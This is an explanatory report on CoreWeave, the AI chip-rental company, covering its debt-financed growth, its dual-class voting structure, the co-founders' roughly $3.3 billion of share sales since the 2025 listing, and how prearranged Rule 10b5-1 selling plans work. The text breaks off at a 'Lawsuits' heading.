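# CoreWeave: the co-founders' share sales and the company's debt

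## What CoreWeave does and who founded it

CoreWeave is an American company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. It fills data centres with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and sells access to them to AI developers and large technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Most of the chips come from Nvidia, the leading maker. CoreWeave is one of the "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips and the data centres around them. They compete with established cloud businesses such as Amazon Web Services (Fortune, 2026). Amazon can pay for new data centres with profits from its other businesses, but CoreWeave has no such profits and borrows most of what it spends on building.

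### From mining to renting chips

CoreWeave began in September 2017 as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation, according to the *Prospectus* for its 2025 share listing. It started in a New Jersey garage and mined ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners then used GPUs to run the calculations that kept the currency's ledger secure, and received new coins in payment. Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, leaving the founders with a large stock of chips that brought in much less money. The same chips suit any work that splits into many parallel calculations, including training and running AI models, so the company began renting them out. It changed its name to CoreWeave in December 2019.

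It stayed small for some years, with revenue of only $16 million in 2022. The AI boom changed that, as the figures in the prospectus and in CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* show:

| Year | Data centres at year end | Power in use at year end | Revenue | Net loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 | about 70 megawatts | $229 million | $594 million |
| 2024 | 32 | about 360 megawatts | $1.9 billion | $863 million |
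| 2025 | 43 | over 850 megawatts | $5.1 billion | $1.2 billion |

By June 2026, CoreWeave was running nearly 50 data centres in North America and Europe, according to 杨 in *CoreWeave三位联创IPO以来套现逾23亿美元，机构股东抛售55亿美元*. The number of sites is a loose guide to the company's size, because CoreWeave counts any leased part of a building that has live power. The amount of electrical power in use is a better guide. It grew about twelvefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the number of sites roughly quadrupled.

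Customers can rent chips and pay as they go, but most of CoreWeave's revenue comes from long contracts, which averaged about five years at the end of 2025. These are "take-or-pay" contracts, meaning the customer commits to a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips. CoreWeave's lenders rely heavily on these committed payments.

Three former commodity traders founded the company and still run it. Michael Intrator is chief executive and chairman, Brian Venturo is chief strategy officer and a director, and Brannin McBee is chief development officer. In his letter to shareholders for 2025, Intrator also names Peter Salanki, the chief technology officer, as a co-founder. The prospectus uses "Co-Founders" only for the other three, and the share-sale totals reported in the press cover the same three.

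Intrator traces CoreWeave's approach to financing to the founders' earlier careers. He writes in the letter that they were risk managers before they built a cloud business, and that they learned to size their bets carefully and "never outrun our contracts". He also told Goldman (2025), in *CoreWeave CEO*, that CoreWeave had invented a new way to finance AI infrastructure. Critics quoted in headlines at the time called the company a "ticking time bomb".

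### The listing of March 2025

CoreWeave's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 28 March 2025. The company and some existing investors had planned to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each, but sold about 37.5 million at $40 (Reuters, *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave prices downsized US IPO at $40 per share*, 2025), 15% below the bottom of the range. The offering raised $1.5 billion, while the original plan would have raised $2.7 billion at the top of the range. Nearly all the shares were newly issued, so most of the money went to the company, which received about $1.42 billion after the banks' fees.

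Nvidia supported the offering with an order of about $250 million, a sixth of the total, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *CoreWeave Goes Public at $40 Per Share, Raises $1.5 Billion*. The price valued CoreWeave at roughly $23 billion, below the $35 billion it had earlier hoped for. Timing was part of the trouble, as the stock market was weak and President Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs a few days later. Intrator still called the listing "incredibly successful" that December. He had some grounds, since the shares closed at $90.66 on the day he said it, more than twice the listing price.

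The founders kept control because CoreWeave's share classes carry different numbers of votes. Each Class A share carries one vote, each Class B share carries ten, and Class C shares carry none. The classes are otherwise identical, except for the right to convert one into another. Immediately after the listing, Intrator held about 37.5% of the votes, Venturo 23.5% and McBee 19.0%. Together they held about 80%, enough to decide who sits on the board.

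At the end of January 2026, CoreWeave had 419 million Class A shares and 107 million Class B shares. The Class B shares were about a fifth of the total but carried about 72% of the votes. Only Class A shares trade on Nasdaq, so a founder who wants to sell Class B shares there must first convert them, one for one, into Class A. Each converted share carries one vote instead of ten. Selling therefore reduces a founder's voting power as well as their stake, though the three founders would have to sell a lot of shares before outside shareholders could outvote them.

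### One dollar through the business

CoreWeave's accounts are easier to follow with a single dollar. The numbers here are invented and round, to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the company borrows $1 at 10% interest and buys chips with it. Spending on things that last for years is called capital expenditure. The company installs the chips in a leased building, and a customer rents them for 45 cents a year. The lease, electricity and staff cost 10 cents a year. After five years the chips are worn out or obsolete, and worth nothing.

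Accountants spread each dollar spent on chips over the chips' expected life, at 20 cents a year, and call this yearly charge depreciation. Recording depreciation uses no cash, because the company spent the cash when it bought the chips.

EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, is what remains of the rent after running costs: 45 cents minus 10, or 35 cents. (Amortisation is the same idea as depreciation, applied to things like patents and purchased software.) Lenders like the measure because it gives a rough idea of how much money a business brings in before it pays them. Free cash flow is stricter. It starts with the cash from operations, after interest, and takes off capital expenditure. Leaving tax aside, the five years look like this:

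| In cents | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five years together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rent from the customer | 45 | 45 | 225 |
| Running costs | −10 | −10 | −50 |
| **EBITDA** | **35** | **35** | **175** |
| Depreciation | −20 | −20 | −100 |
| Interest | −10 | −10 | −50 |
| **Profit** | **5** | **5** | **25** |
| Cash from operations (EBITDA minus interest) | 25 | 25 | 125 |
| Capital expenditure | −100 | 0 | −100 |
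| **Free cash flow** | **−75** | **25** | **25** |

Over the five years, profit and free cash flow both total 25 cents and differ only in timing. The company has collected $1.25 after interest, so it can repay the dollar it borrowed and keep the other 25 cents. But its chips are now worthless, and to stay in business it has to buy new ones, probably with another loan.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips earn rent. If they earn it for four years instead of five, the company collects exactly $1 after interest, all of which goes to repay the loan. EBITDA is 35 cents a year in both cases. It leaves out the cost of the chips, which is by far the largest cost for a business like CoreWeave, so a company can have a healthy EBITDA and still make no money.

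A company that buys more chips every year always has a large share of them in their first year, so its free cash flow can stay deeply negative even if every batch eventually pays off. Intrator gave more or less this explanation in May 2026, when he told Bloomberg, as 杨 reports, that the pressure on CoreWeave's margins was almost a maths problem, because infrastructure takes time to come online. The explanation is reasonable, but for the first few years it would also fit a company whose chips will never pay for themselves. The accounts alone cannot yet show which is true of CoreWeave.

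In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of $3.661 billion and lost $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Its net interest expense was $846 million, about 23% of revenue. For the whole of 2026, the company expects revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion and plans capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion, nearly three times as much.

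CoreWeave also publishes "adjusted" results, which leave out certain items. Adjusted EBITDA, for instance, excludes the cost of paying staff in shares. For 2024, the company reported a net loss of $863 million but an adjusted net loss of $65 million.

### Bond prices, yields and basis points

Some of CoreWeave's debt is in bonds, which are loans that investors can sell to each other. An ordinary bond's payments are fixed at the start and don't change with its price. If a bond pays $9 a year for five years and then returns $100, an investor who buys it for $100 earns 9% a year.

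If investors then start to doubt whether the company can repay, the price might drop to $90. A new buyer still gets $9 a year, which is 10% of the price, and at the end receives $10 more than the bond cost. Together these give a return of about 11.8% a year, which is called the bond's yield. The yield rises when the price falls because the same payments now cost less to buy. The buyer earns it only if the company pays in full, so a high yield on a company's bonds is usually a sign that investors are worried.

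A fall in the price of CoreWeave's bonds makes its next loan more expensive, because investors who can get 11.8% on the old bond will not lend to the company on similar terms for 9%. The fall does not change what CoreWeave owes on bonds it has already sold, but the company needs new loans often because it spends three times its revenue on building.

Changes in yields are often small, so traders measure them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The rise from 9% to 11.8% is 280 basis points. In his 2025 letter, Intrator reports that CoreWeave cut the average cost of its debt by more than 300 basis points that year, which he says saves roughly $700 million a year on the debt it had at year end. Each extra percentage point of interest on that debt would therefore cost the company a little over $200 million a year, and it has borrowed a great deal more since.

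Several pieces of bad news about CoreWeave came out in mid-October 2026. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Co-Founders Sell $2.4 Billion in Shares in 2026* (2026) reported that the three co-founders had sold $3.3 billion of stock since the listing, $2.4 billion of it in 2026. The shares were more than 60% below their peak, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave三位联合创始人自IPO以来合计套现33亿美元，公司发言人称其仍合计持股约20%* (2026). CoreWeave's gross leverage (total debt divided by a year's EBITDA) was reportedly heading for 6.3 times by the end of the year.

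## What the three co-founders sold and what they still own

Co-founders Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee received $3.3 billion, before tax, for CoreWeave shares they sold between August 2025 and mid-October 2026. The total, which Bloomberg published on 16 October, comes from filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Executives must report trades in their own company's shares to the SEC. CoreWeave received none of the money, and the sales did not change what the company owes.

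*CoreWeave's Founders Have Sold $3.3 Billion of Stock Since Its IPO* (Ehsan, 2026) and *危险的信号？* (董, 2026) report Bloomberg's figures for each founder. The table shows them alongside the founders' private sales before the IPO. A star marks a figure calculated by adding or subtracting published figures.

| | Private sales, 2023 and 2024 | Market sales, 2025 | Market sales, 2026 to mid-October | All market sales | Part of his holding at the listing |
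| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrator | $160 million | under $70 million | over $907 million | about $975 million* | 16.5% |
| Venturo | $177 million | about $350 million* | about $915 million* | over $1.2 billion | over 35% |
| McBee | $151 million | about $480 million* | $577 million | $1.06 billion | 40.4% |
| **Together** | **$488 million** | **about $900 million*** | **$2.4 billion** | **$3.3 billion** | |

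The three co-founders' market sales add up to about $3.24 billion, slightly less than the published total. The word "over" can account for the difference, since the published total is right if Venturo sold $1.26 billion. His starred figures assume this amount and could be wrong by $50 million to $100 million.

The last column compares the shares each founder has sold with those he owned at the listing, leaving out options (rights to buy more shares at a set price). Intrator and McBee raised similar amounts of money, but Intrator started with a much larger holding, so he sold only about a sixth of his shares, while McBee sold two-fifths.

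### From private sales to the open market

In the private sales of 2023 and 2024, investors bought shares from existing shareholders, not from CoreWeave. All Global News' *CoreWeave Founders Cash Out Before $4 Billion IPO* gives the split shown in the table. Fortune (2025), citing a report in The Information, also put each founder's sales at $150 million or more. CoreWeave's law firm, Fenwick, lists two such sales, of $642 million in December 2023 and $650 million in November 2024. If the founders sold in those rounds, they received about 38% of the total. The November sale valued CoreWeave at $23 billion, roughly the same as its valuation when it listed four months later.

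After the listing, a lockup barred insiders from selling shares until mid-August 2025. By the end of September, McBee had raised $426 million from sales, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Insiders Sold $1 Billion Post-IPO as AI Rich Cash Out* (2025). That was nearly nine-tenths of everything he sold that year.

Several counts of the selling have come out since then, and they do not all cover the same people:

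| Date of the count | Total since the listing | Whose sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 October 2025 | over $1 billion | all insiders, including directors |
| 29 January 2026 | $1.69 billion | all insiders; the three founders sold $1.09 billion of it |
| 9 June 2026 | over $2.3 billion | executives, mostly the three founders |
| 16 October 2026 | $3.3 billion | the three founders |

The January count is from TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026), which added up Form 144 filings. Insiders file these when they plan to sell, so the total can differ slightly from actual sales. The June count is from Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Founders Have Sold $2.3 Billion in Stock Since IPO* (2026). Its headline attributes the whole sum to the founders, but its opening lines attribute it to the company's executives, with the founders responsible for "the bulk". The founders therefore sold at least about $900 million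 between June and October, and possibly more than $1 billion.

The founders' selling has sped up, as Ehsan writes. They sold about $200 million of stock a month in 2025 and about $250 million a month in 2026. The totals rose much more, from $900 million to $2.4 billion, because the lockup left the founders only four and a half months to sell in 2025, while the 2026 total covers nine and a half months.

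Intrator accounts for all of that increase. His sales rose from at most $16 million a month to about $95 million, which put him among the five biggest insider sellers at US companies over two quarters. McBee's sales fell from roughly $107 million a month to $61 million. Venturo's monthly average rose a little, but he did most of his 2026 selling in the second quarter, when he sold $734 million, the second most of any insider at a US company.

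Venturo had sold about $833 million of stock in 2026 by 9 June, according to *CoreWeave founders sold $2.3 billion worth of stock with their IPO* (Lapshin, 2026). That leaves less than $150 million for his sales in the following four months, so most of the money the founders have raised since June must have gone to Intrator and McBee.

The individual trades are in Form 4 filings, which insiders submit within two business days of a sale. Many of the sales are small compared with the totals. On 6 January 2026 Intrator sold $4.7 million of shares, some of them at $74.40 (PortfolioSavvy, *Michael N. Intrator*, 2026). On 28 July he sold another 307,692 shares at about $65 to $69 each (Filings Track, *Form 4*, 2026), for a total of about $20 million. He sold 200,000 of those from his own account and the rest through Omnadora Capital, a company he controls.

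Venturo has a similar company, West Clay Capital. PortfolioSavvy's *Brian M. Venturo* (2026) shows that it converted 281,250 Class B shares into Class A on 4 March, the day he reported sales of $22.3 million. The founders also hold shares through family trusts, and their wives hold some directly. Published percentages for a founder's stake differ partly because they don't all include the same holdings.

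Venturo's reported family holdings fell by about 3.8 million shares and options in the first half of April. He and his wife reported about 34.3 million between them on 31 March, in a filing that PortfolioSavvy (2026) reproduces. CoreWeave's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sent shareholders before their annual meeting, lists 30.5 million for the family on 15 April. Most of the drop was in West Clay's holding. Gifts could explain some of it, but a large part of Venturo's second-quarter selling probably happened in those two weeks.

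### The price the founders got

Bloomberg calculated that at the closing price on 15 October, the shares the founders had sold were worth nearly a third less than the founders were paid for them. Their average sale price can be estimated from that difference and the closing price.

The closing price that day was $69.69, according to 金融界. If the sold shares were worth exactly a third less, $69.69 was two-thirds of the average sale price:

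$69.69 ÷ 2/3 = about $104.50

"Nearly a third" could also mean 30%, which would put the average sale price at about $99.60 ($69.69 ÷ 0.7). The average was probably between $100 and $105. At those prices, the founders sold 31 to 33 million shares for their $3.3 billion. At the October price, 32 million shares were worth about $2.2 billion, or $1.1 billion less than the founders were paid.

The January count fits this estimate. By then the three had sold about 10.9 million shares for $1.09 billion, an average of $100 a share. McBee averaged about $98, Intrator about $101 and Venturo about $102.

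CoreWeave's shares peaked near $184 in mid-June 2025, two months before the lockup ended, so the founders could not sell at the top. On average they sold at more than 40% below the peak. Selling spared them a further fall of nearly a third on those shares. 董's claim that the timing of the sales spared them a 60% fall therefore overstates how well they did. They bore the whole fall on the shares they kept, and Bloomberg estimated that their combined wealth on paper had dropped by about $15 billion from its peak.

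### How much they still own

CoreWeave responded to the October report by saying that the founders were still three of its six largest shareholders, that they together owned about 20% of the company, and that all the sales had been scheduled in advance. But Lapshin reports that Bloomberg had put their combined stake at about 18% in June, and the founders had since sold roughly $1 billion of shares. Those sales could not have raised their stake, so the two figures must count different things.

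According to the *Proxy Statement*, CoreWeave had 543 million shares of all classes on 15 April 2026. The founders, their families and the trusts and companies connected with them had 113.6 million, or 20.9%, including 7.5 million that they had options to buy but had not yet bought. Without those and a small number of shares about to be awarded as pay, the stake was 106 million, or 19.5%.

Bloomberg's June figure of 18% appears to exclude options. It is consistent with a stake of 19.5% in April followed by two months of heavy selling. Including options would raise the June figure to a little over 19%, which the company could reasonably call "about 20%".

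By mid-October the three co-founders probably owned 15% to 16% of CoreWeave, or 16% to 17% with options. Their 18% stake in June was about 98 million shares. The share price was $98.50 on 9 June and below $70 in late July, so their further $1 billion of sales probably amounted to 10 to 15 million shares. That would leave them with 83 to 88 million shares, out of a total of about 551 million implied by CoreWeave's market value of $38.4 billion on 15 October.

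The company may have used its figures from April. The *Proxy Statement* lists the founders' stake as just over 20%. They are three of the six largest holders listed, along with the investment firm Magnetar, Nvidia and the trading firm Jane Street. Alternatively, the company may have counted only Class A shares in the total, as some SEC filings do, which makes a stake look larger. Venturo's filing for 31 March lists his 28 million shares as 6.2%, but they were about 5.2% of all CoreWeave's shares. Counted against Class A shares alone, the founders' October stake would also be close to 20%.

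The founders' percentage stake has also shrunk because CoreWeave issued new shares. It sold 22.9 million to Nvidia in January 2026, at $87.20 each, and 9.2 million to Jane Street in April, at $109 each, raising $3 billion in total. Those 32 million new shares are about as many as the founders have sold.

Even on the lower estimate, the founders' remaining shares were worth about $6 billion on 15 October, nearly twice what they had received from selling shares since the listing, so they still have a great deal to lose if CoreWeave fails. McBee is the best protected of the three, with nearly 40% of his wealth in cash or similar assets, according to Bloomberg's wealth index.

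### Votes

The founders have kept more of their voting power than of their shares, because they own all the ten-vote Class B shares. These are the company's own figures. The share counts include families, trusts and options:

| | Shares, 15 April 2026 | Votes just after the listing | Votes, 15 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrator | 61.5 million | 37.5% | 38.7% |
| Venturo | 30.5 million | 23.5% | 20.3% |
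| McBee | 21.5 million | 19.0% | 14.6% |

Intrator's share of the votes rose even though he was selling shares, because Venturo and McBee gave up votes when they converted Class B shares to sell them. That made everyone else's votes count for more.

Together the founders had about 70% of the votes in April. The table's last column adds up to slightly more because CoreWeave counts each man's options only in his own percentage. With about 551 million shares in total, roughly 50 million Class B shares are enough for half the votes, because they carry ten votes each and the other 501 million shares carry one. The founders had 100 million Class B shares in April. They have sold more since, but they probably still had about 80 million in October, which would be more than 60% of the votes.

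The co-founders can also add to their Class B shares under a September 2024 agreement that lets them exchange shares they get from older options and awards for Class B shares. At the end of March 2026, the agreement covered options on about 7.2 million shares. Their majority seems safe for now, but they could lose it within a year or two if they keep selling at their 2026 pace.

### Other sellers

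Magnetar has sold more than all three founders together. Lapshin reports that by June 2026 it had sold over $5.5 billion of CoreWeave shares and roughly halved its stake, to 9.7%. Magnetar was also an early lender to CoreWeave, and some of its shares cost it very little. In October 2021, its funds lent the company $50 million through notes they could exchange for shares. In September 2024, the funds exchanged the notes for 24.5 million shares, worth about $980 million at the listing price of $40.

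Magnetar manages other people's money and eventually has to return it, so its sales are weaker evidence of what CoreWeave's managers think than the founders' sales are. But who is selling makes no difference to the share price, and by June Magnetar had sold more than twice as much stock as the founders.

Jack Cogen, a private investor who had been on CoreWeave's board since 2017, sold $477 million of shares in the third quarter of 2025, more than McBee did. He sold little after that, and by late January his total was about $497 million, from roughly 5.35 million shares at an average of $93. In April he and his family still had 15.3 million shares, mostly through companies and trusts. On 16 April he told the board that he would not stand for re-election at the annual meeting in June. Directors who leave a board generally no longer have to report their trades, so outsiders may not see what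 he has done with his remaining shares.

Finance chief Nitin Agrawal, general counsel Kristen McVeety and senior engineering executive Chen Goldberg have sold regularly but on a much smaller scale. TheEnergyMag gives no separate totals for them, but its January count, excluding the founders and Cogen, comes to about $100 million for all other insiders combined. Agrawal and his family had about 506,000 shares in April, worth about $35 million at the October price. That includes some shares he was about to receive as pay.

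Peter Salanki, the technology chief whom Intrator also calls a co-founder, had filed no notices of planned sales by late January.

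## How prearranged selling plans work and what insider sales reveal

The founders sell their shares through written plans they set up months ahead under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1. Each plan sets how many shares a founder may sell, over what period and at what minimum price, and a broker then makes the sales. This gives the founder a defence against insider trading charges. He still decides whether to have a plan, how large to make it and when it should start, so the plan does not explain why he wants to sell.

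### The defence a plan provides

Under US law, insider trading means buying or selling a company's shares on the basis of material nonpublic information, in breach of a duty to the company or its shareholders. CoreWeave's *Insider Trading Policy* (2026) defines information as material if a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when deciding whether to trade. Its examples include financial results, large contracts, new borrowing and changes to data centres. The top executives of a fast-growing company have such information nearly all the time, so it is hard for them to sell shares without risking a breach of the law.

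US courts once disagreed about how closely a trade had to be linked to inside information. The SEC settled the question in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1, as its *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) explains. Under the rule, the link is close enough if the person was aware of the information when they traded. Deliberately avoiding the knowledge or being reckless about it also counts as awareness.

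The same rule gives a defence to insiders who adopt a written selling plan while unaware of any material nonpublic information. They can let the plan run even if they later learn something important, but they have to show that it met the rule's conditions. The defence covers only insider trading, so an executive who misleads investors can still face a fraud claim.

Intrator's sales on 5 November 2025 show how useful the defence can be. He sold shares that day at about $112 to $113 under a plan he had adopted on 23 May, according to his filing on PortfolioSavvy. Five days later CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast because of delays at some of its data centres, and the shares dropped 6% in after-hours trading (Fortune, 2025). By 25 November, when the finance chief sold some of his own shares, the price had fallen to about $66 (PortfolioSavvy's *Nitin Agrawal*, 2025).

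The quarter had ended five weeks before Intrator's sale, so he may well have known about the delays. The company's trading policy barred executives from placing an ordinary sell order that day. But the test under Rule 10b5-1 is what he knew in May, when he adopted the plan.

### Setting up a plan

The original rule was easy to abuse. Some insiders ran several plans at once and cancelled the trades that no longer suited them. Others began selling on the day they adopted a plan. The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022, and the new conditions took effect in February 2023. CoreWeave's policy includes these conditions and adds others.

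A CoreWeave executive can adopt a plan only while the company's trading window is open. The window opens two full trading days after CoreWeave publishes its quarterly results and closes on the 14th of the last month of the quarter. The executive must certify in writing that they are not aware of any material nonpublic information and are acting in good faith. CoreWeave's compliance officer must approve the plan, and Morgan Stanley administers it.

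The executive then has to wait through a "cooling-off period" before selling. For directors and officers, according to the SEC's fact sheet *Rule 10b5-1*, it lasts until the later of 90 days after they adopt the plan or two business days after the company reports its results for the quarter in which they adopted it, up to a maximum of 120 days. The two-day count starts when the company files its full quarterly or annual report, not when it issues an earnings press release, as JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Final Amendments to Rule 10b5-1 and Related Disclosure Requirements* explains.

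Intrator adopted a prearranged selling plan on 20 November 2025. Ninety days later was 18 February 2026, but CoreWeave did not file its annual report until 2 March, so the cooling-off period ran until about 4 March. The plan scheduled the first sale later still, for about 1 April, 132 days after he adopted it.

The wait between making a plan and selling under it is meant to ensure that any inside information is outdated before the insider sells. By the time selling starts, the company has normally published its results for the quarter in which the insider made the plan. The wait is less effective for problems that take longer to surface, such as a dispute with a large customer or a data centre that will be a year late.

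Insiders can have only one plan in operation at a time. They may adopt the next one early, as long as its sales begin after the old plan's have finished. They can use a single-trade plan only once in 12 months. According to JD Supra, changing the number of shares, the price or the timing counts as ending the plan and adopting a new one, so the insider has to wait again.

Cancelling a plan is easier. CoreWeave's compliance officer has to approve it, but an insider who just wants to stop selling faces no cooling-off period. Insider trading requires a trade, so an executive does not break that law by cancelling a plan because of good news that is not yet public. But the SEC requires insiders to act in good faith throughout a plan, and a well-timed cancellation could cast doubt on whether they did.

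### What outsiders can see

Outsiders learn about a plan and its sales from three kinds of document. The company's quarterly or annual report lists the plans that directors and officers adopted or ended during the quarter, with the dates and the maximum number of shares. An insider files Form 144 at about the time of the order, and must file Form 4 within two business days after the trade. McBee's trades of 9 September 2025 appeared on the evening of 11 September, with a net value of $62 million (PortfolioSavvy's *Brannin McBee* (2025)). Since April 2023, Form 4 has had a box for trades under a Rule 10b5-1 plan.

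Under this timetable, shareholders usually learn of a new plan before the selling begins, because the report that discloses the plan also starts the two-day count. But the warning can be short, and it comes long after the plan is adopted. Intrator's November 2025 plan, for example, became public 102 days after he adopted it.

Companies do not have to publish the minimum prices, and CoreWeave says only that each founder's sales depend on "certain threshold prices". Companies have good reason to keep them secret, because traders who knew that a founder would sell millions of shares at $100 could sell just before the price got there. But without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether a founder is holding out for a high price or would sell at almost any price.

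### The founders' plans

CoreWeave (2026) lists the three plans of November 2025 in its annual report, and CoreWeave (2026) adds McBee's next plan in its report for the first quarter of 2026. The totals below include shares that belong to the founders' families, trusts and companies:

| Founder | Adopted | Maximum shares | Selling period (start dates are estimates) | Days from adoption to start |
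| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venturo | 13 November 2025 | 7.4 million | 1 April to 31 December 2026 | 139 |
| McBee | 17 November 2025 | 4.0 million | 23 February to 29 April 2026 | 98 |
| Intrator | 20 November 2025 | 9.1 million | 1 April to 30 September 2026 | 132 |
| McBee | 5 March 2026 | 6.0 million | 8 June to 26 August 2026 | 95 |

McBee's November plan would have lost its legal protection if it had started on 23 February, because CoreWeave did not file its annual report until a week later.

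The founders also had earlier plans. Intrator adopted one in May 2025, less than two months after the listing and while the lockup was still in force, and was selling under it by 27 August (PortfolioSavvy). McBee adopted one on 2 September 2025 and was still using it on 17 February 2026 (PortfolioSavvy, 2026). He could not have used that plan for the hundreds of millions of dollars of stock he sold in August and September 2025, because of the 90-day wait. Bloomberg reported that those sales were also prearranged, so he must have had an earlier plan.

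All three founders adopted plans within eight days in November 2025, and finance chief Nitin Agrawal and engineering executive Chen Goldberg changed theirs in the same period. The trading window is enough to explain the timing, though it looks coordinated. Executives who want to sell regularly have only about a month each quarter to set up a plan. CoreWeave published its results after the market closed on Monday 10 November, so the window opened on Thursday the 13th, the day Venturo adopted his plan.

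A founder may sell much less than a plan's maximum. McBee's two plans in the table covered 10 million shares. He sold $577 million worth of shares in 2026 up to mid-October. Even at $59.51, the lowest price of the year to that point, that would be only 9.7 million shares, and he sold some of them under the September plan. At more typical prices, it would be 6 to 8 million. His price thresholds probably stopped some of the sales.

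A plan's end date is also a poor guide to how fast a founder will sell. Venturo's plan had nine months to run, but he sold $734 million of stock in the first three, the second quarter. At about $100 a share, that would be 7.3 million shares, nearly everything the plan allowed. A price threshold could explain this too, since the broker could sell a large block quickly once the price rose above it.

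Intrator's sales have been much more regular. He sold 307,692 shares on 28 July and the same number on 11 August, both Tuesdays. That is 8 million divided by 26, and his plan lasted 26 weeks, so he had probably arranged to sell 8 million shares in equal weekly amounts. He received only $65 to $69 a share in July, so the threshold for those shares can't have been higher than that. The price was about $66 a few days after he adopted the plan. He had therefore arranged to sell at least some of his shares without waiting for the price to recover.

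Insiders can end one selling plan and adopt a larger one, as director Jack Cogen did. He had a plan to sell up to 2 million shares between January and June 2026. On 3 March, six weeks before he told the board he was leaving, he ended it and adopted another for up to 6 million shares, starting on 8 June. CoreWeave's report does not give his reasons.

The plans in the table cannot cover sales by McBee after 26 August or by Intrator after 30 September. CoreWeave should have disclosed any plans they adopted between April and September in its quarterly reports, which it filed on 12 August and 12 November according to Equibles, a website that tracks company filings.

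### Did the founders time their sales well?

The founders adopted their November plans just after bad news, when the shares had fallen by more than half from their June peak. If they had wanted to profit from inside information, they would have done better to adopt the plans before the forecast was cut. To exploit the October 2026 fall, they would have had to foresee it 11 months ahead. McBee adopted his March plan seven months before that fall, which is still a long time for such a volatile stock.

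A prearranged sale can also come at a bad time for the seller. Intrator sold shares on 11 August 2026 for about $27.4 million, or $89 a share, according to The Motley Fool's *CoreWeave's CEO Sold Stock as Revenue Doubled. Here's What to Know*. That evening CoreWeave reported that its revenue had more than doubled, and the shares rose more than 14% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune. At the higher price, the shares he had sold would have been worth nearly $4 million more. On the same day he told analysts that "our conviction in our strategy has never been stronger", a remark Ehsan contrasts with his share sales.

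The certification is harder for outsiders to judge. Shareholders cannot see what the founders knew when they adopted their plans, so they have to trust the founders and the compliance officer. CoreWeave's policy lists significant new contracts and financing as possible inside information, and the company is almost always negotiating one or the other. For instance, McBee adopted his second plan on 5 March 2026, and CoreWeave signed a new credit agreement with a group of banks on 30 March. This does not make his certification false, since early talks may not be material. A large new loan might well have pushed the shares up, too, in which case knowing about it would not have helped a seller.

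### What research says about insider sales

Insiders' purchases have generally been a better guide to future share prices than their sales. Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading*, studied trades that US insiders reported between 1975 and 1996. The shares that insiders bought later earned over 6% a year more than their risk would predict. The difference was not statistically significant for the shares they sold. The usual explanation is that insiders buy mainly because they expect the price to rise, but may sell to pay tax, buy a house or avoid having all their money in one company.

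That evidence suggests the founders' sales reveal little about CoreWeave's prospects, but research on Rule 10b5-1 plans is less reassuring. The SEC cites several studies in which insiders who traded under plans did better than insiders who traded without them, the opposite of what one would expect if plans kept inside information out of trading. One of these studies, Jagolinzer's *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009), found that sales under plans tended to come after the shares had risen and before they fell. It also found that insiders tended to cancel their plans shortly before the company's performance improved.

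*Gaming the System* (Larcker et al., 2021) looked for signs of abuse in plan sales between January 2016 and May 2020. Trades within 30 days of a plan's adoption were about 50% larger than trades six months or more after it. The paper's three warning signs were a short wait before the first sale, a plan with only one trade, and a sale before the company reported its results for the quarter in which the insider adopted the plan.

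The founders' four plans show none of these signs. The founders planned to wait at least 95 days, and their plans allowed for many sales. But under the tighter rules, any officer who wants the defence can no longer choose a short wait, so the lack of these signs is weaker evidence of good conduct than it would have been in 2019.

All of this research uses trades from before the rules changed in 2023. The longer wait now required prevents the quickest and most suspicious trades, so the older results probably overstate how much inside information affects plan sales today. The results are also averages over many companies, so they cannot show whether a particular founder had inside information.

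### Standard practice or a bad sign?

In October, CoreWeave called the sales "pre-scheduled, fully disclosed, and entirely standard." Its filings support "pre-scheduled," but "fully disclosed" goes too far because the plans' price thresholds are secret. Such plans are standard, and CoreWeave's policy strongly recommends them to its officers. The amounts are much less ordinary, since Venturo and Intrator have been among the biggest insider sellers in the country.

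Nejat Seyhun, a University of Michigan professor who studies insider trading, told Bloomberg in June that such large sales naturally attract attention but reflect how many shares the founders had to begin with, 杨 reports. Seyhun does not automatically defend selling plans, and he co-wrote one of the studies that the SEC cited when it tightened the rule.

The founders also have good reason to sell, since most of their wealth is in one volatile stock. In June the company said they used the plans to diversify and to have cash available. Selling is the simplest way for them to reduce their dependence on CoreWeave under its trading policy. Executives may not use options or other contracts to protect themselves against a fall in the share price, and they need approval to borrow against their shares.

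Paul Meeks, head of technology research at Freedom Capital Markets, said in June that the selling plainly looked bad and that he had raised his concerns with CoreWeave's executives in person several times. But he also thought people were exaggerating the importance of the sales, and he kept a price target of $151 on the shares, nearly 50% above the price at the time.

The need to diversify explains why the founders sell, but not how fast they sell. Intrator sold little in 2025, but that November he adopted a plan to sell up to 9 million shares, at least some of them at prices in the $60s. McBee raised his maximum from 4 million shares to 6 million in his next plan. Founders confident that the shares were far too cheap could have waited or set higher minimum prices. Their decisions suggest they thought the shares could easily fall further, or valued the cash more than a possible recovery.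 Neither would mean they expected CoreWeave to fail, particularly as they kept most of their shares.

### Lawsuits

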